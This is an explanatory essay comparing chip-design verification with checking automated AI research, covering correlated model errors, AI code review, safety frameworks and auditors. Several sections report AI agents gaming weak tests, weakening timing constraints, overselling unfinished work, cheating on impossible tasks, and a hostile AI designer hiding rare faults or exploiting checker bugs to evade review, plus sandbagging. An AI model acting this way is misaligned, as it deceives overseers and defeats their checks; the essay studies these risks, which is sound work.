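Chip companies have long reduced the risk by having one engineer write the design and another the tests. They could do the same with two AI models, but this would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

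### Programs that fail together

Software researchers studied this question decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

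*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. All were right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed.

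More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tested and corrected. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

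In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 cases of programs failing together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different companies' agents had written them in different languages.

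The most common mistake was in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller one sometimes contains them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) also contains them. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

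Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a group of three taking the majority answer failed on 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. But a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a broader experiment, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct answers from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting delivered less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

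Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. When both were wrong, models from the same company were more likely to agree, and so were more accurate models, even if different companies had built them. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but another accurate model is more likely to share the ones they do make.

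### Agreement that a program has proved

Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, used agreement between models to choose which AI-written circuits to trust before anyone has written a reliable test. Four models from different companies each wrote up to five circuits for every specification. An equivalence checker then sorted the circuits into groups that it had proved to behave identically for every sequence of inputs. The more companies' models appeared in the largest group, the more likely that group was to pass the benchmark's official tests:

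| Models in the largest group | Specifications | Passed the official tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 63% |

The checker had proved that the circuits in each group were equivalent, so in the one failure among the 19, four separately trained models had made the same mistake. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 99 percent. Some of the apparent benefit may also come from easy specifications, where models are more likely to agree and to be right. The other 51 specifications still need ordinary verification.

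Proof mattered because AI-written tests were a poor way to decide whether circuits behaved the same way. Alvanaki and colleagues also grouped the same circuits by their behaviour in simulation. Of the groups with circuits from all four models, 84 percent were correct when Gemini or GPT wrote the tests, but only 43 percent were when Claude did. In one case, four faulty circuits ended up in a group with sixteen correct ones because none of Claude's tests used an input that distinguished them.

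They also asked models to judge circuits by reading them. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29 percent of the faulty circuits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 3 percent of them, but also only 14 percent of the correct ones. More recent models seem to lean towards caution. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), five commercial models each made 228 judgements and accepted between zero and four faulty designs, but they routinely rejected correct ones. One model reported 98 percent confidence in a rejection based on an error about how SystemVerilog handles the width of numbers.

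The order in which a model gave its verdict and its reasoning also mattered. One model that had to give its verdict first approved a circuit with complete confidence, then worked through the possible inputs and concluded that the circuit computed the wrong function. Such contradictions disappeared in all twelve models tested when they had to reason first.

### Passing a test without meeting its purpose

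An agent that keeps working until its tests pass will exploit weak tests, whether or not it appears to intend to cheat. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the tests that came with a collection of small chip projects. AI-written designs passed them 95 to 97 percent of the time as long as they compiled. The typical project's tests covered about 67 percent of the design and contained a single assertion.

Better tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HORIZON, an agent built at Nvidia that edits a design, runs the benchmark's tests and tries again without human help. It passed 47.8 percent of the tasks on its first attempt and eventually passed all but one, whose specification contradicted its test. On tasks that involved writing checkers for other designs, its success rate rose from 3.8 to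 100 percent. But the agent was scored on the same tests it had used for feedback, so the result doesn't show how its designs would do on tests it had never run. Yu and colleagues say they have not solved chip design.

An agent could also weaken a requirement. If place and route leaves one path too slow, the agent could shorten the wires or set the timing analyser to ignore the path. Both changes remove the failure from the report. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark to prevent such shortcuts. Agents cannot edit the official tests or reference models, and the final evaluation rebuilds the design with clean scripts, tests it under conditions the agent hasn't seen, and checks for paths without a timing requirement.

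These are precautions, and few published studies measure how often hardware agents weaken constraints. Engineers who use agents can similarly keep the requirements where the agent cannot change them and review any timing exception it requests.

### Google's disputed placement method

A tool can check whether a layout is legal, but showing that one layout method is better than another is much harder. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that they had used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to place the large blocks of a chip. They wrote that the method took less than six hours and matched or beat human experts.

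People could use one of the method's layouts without trusting the method, because the usual programs could check the shapes, connections and timing as they would for a layout drawn by a person. Zang and colleagues report that industrial chips that used this approach have gone to manufacture. This is good evidence that the layouts worked, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

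In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the unpublished parts of Google's software and ran it on several public designs. The group found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used for the 386, generally did as well as Google's method or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had left out the method's training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped too soon. Outsiders could not fully repeat the original training because Google's chip designs were not public. Another prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Nature kept the paper and published an addendum in 2024, but the two sides still disagreed.

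The argument was about which designs to compare, how much computing time to allow, how to measure quality and how well the older methods were tuned. No layout checker could settle those questions. Both sides would have needed to run the methods on the same designs under conditions agreed in advance.

### An architect in the loop or full autonomy

In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) proposes a method that keeps an engineer closely involved. An agent divides a processor into parts, then writes the RTL and a test for each. When a test fails, the agent suggests a repair, which an engineer must approve. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, the engineer can take over. Mohammed used the method to build two simple processors, using about a million tokens for each.

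The agent was good at individual parts but often failed to make them fit together. Different parts used different codes for the same instruction, and connections had a different width at each end. One processor couldn't fetch instructions because the agent had not created the file that held them. Mohammed compares the agent to a junior engineer and wants future agents to ask about gaps in a specification before starting.

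One argument for more autonomy is that hardware designers are scarce. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) lists about 78,100 hardware designers and 1.8 million software developers. Workshop participants recommended systems that keep people in the loop, but they also wanted AI that could take a chip from its architecture to a finished layout.

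Zang and colleagues argue that an unreliable model can safely search for a design if reliable tools decide whether to accept it, and that the tools' error messages can guide each new attempt. Zhou and colleagues mention Design Conductor, an agent that turned a short specification into a processor layout that met its timing requirements. But when Zang and colleagues wrote their survey in 2025, no language-model agent had taken an industrial chip to tapeout without human help.

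Their argument is convincing for steps with an exact check. A timing analyser applies the same check whether a person or an agent moved a wire. The argument is weaker for the step from prose to RTL, where an agent may also have written the test its work must pass.

Having an engineer approve every repair doesn't solve this problem either. In Mohammed's loop, the engineer sees a repair only after a test has failed, and in the eight-bit example no test fails. The engineer could approve hundreds of sensible repairs without learning that the agent had chosen the wrong cycle. Reading the specification and test plan before the agent starts would take less time, and could lead the engineer to ask which cycle is correct while settling it takes only a one-line edit.

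## How AI research is being automated and checked

Leading AI companies use agents in their own research much as chip companies use them in circuit design. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and suggest what to try next, and the findings are used to build the agent's successor. By November 2026, one company said this automation had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

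### How far automation has gone

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

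*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) separates the engineering tasks in AI research, such as implementing experiments and fixing bugs, from the scientific ones, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting unexpected results. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

It is harder to establish whether all this makes AI improve faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the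 benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

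If overall progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. Suppose each had contributed half of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate. Algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

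rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up. However, METR has found in earlier research that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and a different model of research would give a different multiple.

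Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. By Cotra's account, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

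Google DeepMind had described a slower change in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code without significantly speeding up its progress, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure is compatible with Anthropic's 80 percent, because a change that an agent wrote and an engineer redirected would count towards both. In late November, though, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people may still have been steering most of the work. His remark is harder to reconcile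 with October's finding that progress had not sped up significantly.

### Expert disagreement and lost oversight

*When AI Builds AI* reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

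Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the argument, because the two groups make different assumptions about how research works. Suppose agents take over all of a company's coding and its models improve only slightly faster. The first group could conclude that the remaining human tasks are holding back progress and will soon be automated too, while the second could conclude that coding was never the main constraint. Forecasts have also been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the workshop report, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

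There was less disagreement about oversight. Toner and colleagues write that people could in principle supervise AI researchers closely, but that human researchers already have trouble fully understanding what current systems produce. More automation would probably leave people with fewer outputs they can read and less time to review them, and competition would discourage companies from slowing down. Anthropic has since found that human code review is a bottleneck. One employee describes having "no idea what I've been up to anymore" on days when everything breaks.

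### What people check, from code to safety assessment

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new filter for training data makes models better at mathematics. If the idea works, it will pass through five products on its way to the public. Companies differ in how they check these products and publish only some of the details, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Product | What serves as the specification | Main checks | Who reviews | Who approves |
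|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | A researcher's request, usually in prose | Software tests and AI reviewers | The engineer or researcher directing the agent | The same person or a colleague |
| Experimental result | A question and a scoring method | Statistics, repeated runs and new test data | The research team | The lead researcher |
| Training run | Settings, and a forecast from smaller runs | Alarms for crashes and unexpected error rates | Engineers watching the run | Managers who allocate computing power |
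| Trained model | A prose account of how it should behave, and target scores | Benchmarks, attempted misuse and tests for dangerous abilities | Evaluation and safety teams, sometimes with outsiders | Company leaders |
| Safety assessment | The company's safety framework | Few automatic ones | Safety staff, sometimes with outsiders | Company leaders |

The researcher asks an agent to train two small models, one on filtered web pages and one on the same number of unfiltered pages, then give both the same 1,000 questions. Tests can show that the code runs and that the data reaches the right place. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to the codebase. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. People still review code, though researchers disagree about how much of it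 they need to read.

The model trained on filtered pages answered 620 questions correctly, and the other answered 550. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. But the filter happened to favour pages containing 200 of the test questions, along with their answers. On the other 800 questions, both models scored 440. The whole improvement came from the leaked questions, where the first model scored 180 and the second 110. The code worked as the agent intended, and the tests passed because nobody had thought to check for leaks.

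A result can also be correct but too narrow to rely on. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 percent, a strong model that reached 70 percent under weak supervision would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people could not have learned this from the score alone.

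If the team trusts its result, it uses the filter in a large training run. Agents are useful when such a run fails obviously. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude changed one setting at a time, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. But a run with a worthless filter may finish without producing an error.

Training also depends on automatic scoring. An employee of an AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Companies also use language models to filter training data and grade answers. A scoring mistake in training can do more damage than one in an ordinary test, because training may reward the model for exploiting it.

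The specification for the finished model is partly prose. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, explains how the company wants the model to behave and why. No equivalence checker can compare that document with the billions of numbers inside the model, so evaluators have to test samples of its behaviour. The safety assessment then argues from those tests and the company's precautions that the remaining risk is acceptable, and somebody has to judge whether that argument is sound.

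### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results are easy to verify, such as competition programming problems, from fuzzy tasks, which need judgement. He argues that fuzzy tasks are harder to automate and that they are why alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is difficult to automate.

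Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to investigate next is a less clearly defined task. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the human choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The judge was another Claude model that could see how each session ended, so measuring progress on this task also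 depended on an AI's judgement.

Some tasks look crisp but depend on judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, gives writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task, but acknowledges that it involves many judgements about details. In the filter experiment, one of those details was whether to look for leaked questions.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to correct errors. In most fields, later research or practical use exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. If the filter is worthless, for example, the next model may do worse than expected and prompt someone to investigate. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, they may discover the mistake only after the company has released it and it has caused catastrophic harm.

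Researchers should be able to catch some mistakes earlier by deliberately training a small model to behave badly in secret and testing whether their methods detect it. This test is safe, but they still have to assume that the methods will work on a more capable model whose flaws nobody planted. Anthropic's supervision result did not transfer cleanly, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

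### Evaluating the output or the process

When people can't fully check research, they often consider how it was produced. Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research gives the example of a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader can evaluate the output by checking the physics, or the process by asking who the professors are and how they worked. In practice, most judgements combine the two. In chip design, equivalence checking evaluates an output, while qualifying a synthesis tool evaluates a process.

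Carlsmith points out that human research usually comes with evidence about how it was done. A reviewer may know that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, even if the colleague makes mistakes. An AI agent may have learned to produce whatever earns a high score, so its output needs closer checking. An evaluation can fail because the agent cheats or because the reviewer can't judge the work. Good results on past tasks are less reassuring if a system is deliberately sabotaging its research.

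Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about much of the field. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating through experiments. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because reviewers mostly have to think about the argument, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good. He therefore suggests first automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using that research to develop and test better ways of evaluating the rest. The plan depends on trustworthy early experiments, but automated checks on agents' work have often failed.

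### How often automated checks miss bad work

METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Later studies have measured several kinds of failure.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a paper from the research organisation Transluce, reports overselling in 34.7 percent of transcripts from a collection called SWE-chat, but in only 5.7 percent of Transluce's internal transcripts. Overselling includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. Claude Opus 5 classified the transcripts and people spot-checked the results, so the figures depend partly on the accuracy of an AI judge.

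In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, reviewers found that at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. The tasks came from a test suite called Time Horizon 1.1.

*SpecBench* compares the pass rate of an agent's program on validation tests with its pass rate on held-out tests. A large gap means that the program passes the validation tests without doing everything the specification requires. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Most of these failures came from special cases and interactions between features, and few from deliberate tricks. Letting the agent search for longer generally didn't help.

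Newer models often cheat less on the same test. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model cheated on impossible tasks 37.5 percent of the time without general instructions, compared with 45 percent for earlier Opus models. But companies give newer models longer and harder tasks, where cheating is more common, so the rate in research may not fall.

### Proofs that a small program can check

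Mathematics offers a much better check. A mathematician, or an AI model, can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies every step, much as one can recheck a SAT solver's certificate. The program accepts this proof, for example:

```
theorem subtraction : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

In Lean, a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 is valid when 2 and 3 are natural numbers, because Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers to stop at zero. Someone who expects −1 has misunderstood the definition. People therefore still need to read the statement and its definitions, but they can leave the proof to the checker.

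In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space, as a rotation does. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place, and mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator of a certain kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must similarly map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

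A reader who trusts the checkers still has to confirm that they checked the right theorem. If the formal statement had omitted the requirement of infinitely many dimensions, a one-dimensional space would have been a valid but worthless counterexample, because its only subspaces are a single point and the whole space, and the problem excludes both. An expert can look for such an omission by reading a few lines of definitions, however long the proof is.

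Most AI research has no theorem to prove. The proof checker Lean could verify that a program calculates scores correctly, but not that the test questions measure mathematical ability or that a filter will help a larger model.

### Safety frameworks and outside auditors

AI companies' safety frameworks state in advance which abilities or developments would require stronger precautions. A company typically writes its own framework, gathers the evidence and decides whether it has reached a threshold. This can leave outsiders with a simpler picture than the company has. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just under twofold, and that it considered a higher figure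 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in that version.

Outside reviewers have already challenged such assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and said the argument did not account for how much research could speed up before it was fully automated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. It agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but says they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out in November, almost four months after that date. Anthropic could redact confidential information from it, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

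Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready.

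Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists their tasks, which include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents, and monitoring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. The evaluators could then examine evidence the public can't see, but their influence on a release will also depend on whether they see it before the company decides and whether the company has to wait for their answer.

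## Where the comparison between chips and AI research holds and fails

AI agents now write far more code than people can read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's main codebase took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reading one day's September output would take 625 people eight hours. When software began producing netlists, chip engineers stopped reading gates but kept reading RTL. Whether people can safely stop reading AI-written code depends partly on whether it is more like a netlist or more like RTL.

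### Whether people need to read AI-written code

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described steps by which a team hands its programming over to AI. In the later steps, people stop reviewing code and instead improve the specifications and background information the agent uses. When a change goes wrong, they ask what the agent hadn't been told. Cherny puts Anthropic at the third step, moving towards the fourth, and advises other teams to make sure they can trust their automatic checks before they follow.

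Wang describes how Anthropic reviews changes to Claude Code, about 90 percent of which Claude writes. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change before anyone else sees it. Several agents then look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and there is a separate security review. A program sorts changes by risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, customers get it gradually, and the team can quickly withdraw it. Anthropic had said in an earlier post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, that approving changes was "still a human call," but some low-risk changes now need no human approval.

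From June to September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. This is good evidence for Cherny's approach. But if changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would still have undone 20 percent more changes in total. The share of changes undone also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

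Critics of the approach worry most about those unnoticed faults. They argue that correcting software from its results removes the errors that show up in tests, scores and crashes, and leaves the rest. A faulty experiment can finish normally and produce a plausible number. Suppose a scoring program counts blank answers as correct. A training technique that makes a model leave 50 of 1,000 questions blank could appear to raise its score by up to five percentage points, even if the software passes every test of whether data reaches the right place. Researchers might adopt this technique and drop a better one. They are also more likely to investigate a disappointing result than a welcome one. The critics want experts to read at least the most important code until somebody shows that automatic checks reliably catch such errors.

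More rounds of correction don't necessarily help. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one change that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's commentary on the process, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The chip record suggests that whether people need to read AI-written code depends on what the code can be compared with, an answer that neither side gives. Engineers stopped reading gates because a program could prove that the netlist matched the RTL. Some AI-written code has a similar reference. If an agent speeds up an existing program or translates it into another language, the old version defines exactly what the new one should do. Code that an agent writes from a researcher's request, like RTL, can be compared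 only with prose, and reading RTL uncovered a fifth of the bugs that Intel recorded in the Pentium 4. The critics therefore have the better precedent for experiments and scoring programs.

Cherny's side can also cite chip practice. Anthropic says, according to InfoQ, that nobody has a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, and nobody at a chip company understands a whole processor in detail either. But on a chip project, somebody usually understands each part. A coding tool is also much easier to repair than a chip, so its developers can tolerate more missed bugs. But when faulty experiment code is withdrawn, the conclusions researchers have already drawn from it remain.

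### What a model should do and what its code reveals

People learn less about a trained model by reading its code than they do about a chip. RTL determines what a correctly manufactured chip does in each clock cycle. Training code determines only how a model's billions of parameters change in response to data, and an engineer could understand every line without knowing whether the finished model will lie to a user. The critics who want people to read code accept this, but reply that evidence about the model comes from running evaluation code, so somebody must know what that code measures.

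Chip engineers also have to test the finished chip, because the RTL doesn't determine how it behaves when it is hot or short of power. But they can compare the chip's outputs with those predicted from the RTL, whereas evaluators have no such prediction for most of what a language model does.

One suggestion is to borrow the idea of coverage from chip testing. Chip tests aim to execute every line of RTL, so a model's tests could aim to switch each of its neurons (simple calculating units) on and off at least once. This would expose large gaps in the tests, but it wouldn't show that the model behaved well, just as full code coverage doesn't show that a chip gives the right answers.

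A model also lacks a complete specification. Chips lack one too, as Spectre and the queue's seventeenth number show, but the architect could settle the question about the queue, and everyone could then recognise the right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how far a model's good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour where a mistake could be catastrophic. Researchers can't safely find out by putting the model in that position. Nineteenth-century physicists were also widely mistaken, in believing that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but they could test that belief safely.

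Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that research on making AI more capable has evaluation problems too. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve them, and until they do, the problems may slow that research as well. Carlsmith acknowledges that mistakes in capabilities research may matter less, and that solutions could arrive too late to help with alignment.

### Designers that work against the check

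Chip checks are mostly designed to catch accidental errors. But several participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe worried that AI systems with unwanted goals could use automated research to pursue those goals if people were no longer watching closely.

Testing is much weaker against a hostile designer. Random tests catch common faults but usually miss very rare ones. An honest designer makes both common and rare mistakes, but a hostile one can choose a rare fault, or one that avoids the tested inputs if it knows what they are. Safety researchers have similarly pointed out that design rules usually produce a sound bridge when the engineer wants one, but someone who wanted the bridge to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down.

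Bowkis and colleagues argue that a milder version of the problem can arise without hostile intent. If training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Chip designers had little reason to expect this from a logic synthesis program, which optimises for speed and area rather than an engineer's approval.

The best reply is that a proof is valid no matter who wrote it. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, repeats the saying that whatever you can validate, you can automate. If an AI model writes a false proof, a proof checker will reject it unless the proof happens to exploit an unknown bug in the checker. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing. A hostile AI designer would increase both risks, because it could search for bugs in the checker or write a subtly wrong statement for people to approve.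 This is a reason to use small, well-studied checkers and to have people write, or at least read, the statements being proved.

Proof also can't reveal whether an AI system deliberately handed in worse research than it was capable of. Carlsmith lists this among the ways automated alignment research could fail.

### When the checker is the same model

An AI company can easily use one model as both designer and checker. paddo points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's published process is Claude, so five votes may share the same blind spot. In paddo's trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

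For about five weeks in September and October 2026, paddo also had other companies' models review code. They reviewed a change after Claude had 51 times. In 45 of these reviews they found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 they found a serious one, such as a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of their findings were wrong.

These figures are rough, as paddo says. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found, so part of the benefit may come from reviewing the code twice. Using a different model is still the natural equivalent of assigning a chip's tests to a different engineer. But it will miss mistakes that models from different companies share, and every model failed on one of paddo's test changes.

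Shared mistakes matter even more when a company combines several studies into one judgement about safety. Three studies that each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault will all miss it one time in a thousand if they are independent, but perhaps one time in ten if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents with the same weights and training data could produce studies that are more alike than those by different people, and that reviewers may not know how much to adjust for this. A safety assessment could then be badly wrong even if it reported each study correctly.

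### Where AI development could have a gate

AI development has no single costly moment like tapeout. Companies change their code constantly, and Toner and colleagues found that they often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. A check at public release may therefore come after a company has begun using the model to develop the next one.

AI companies make a few decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or publishing a model's weights. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next, which then joins the workforce that assesses the one after it. This suggests that the closest equivalent of tapeout is the decision to let a new model do research. The equivalence is imperfect because the cost of masks forces every chip company to stop and decide, while an AI company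 would have to impose the delay on itself as its competitors carried on.

Carlsmith describes a way to avoid stopping, in which people evaluate automated research as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem. This seems reasonable for work that a company can undo, but it gives less protection where one undetected error could do lasting harm.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe instead of relying on samples of their behaviour. *Provably Safe Systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, calls such proof the only path to controllable AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world with a formal definition of safety, then proving that an AI system meets the definition.

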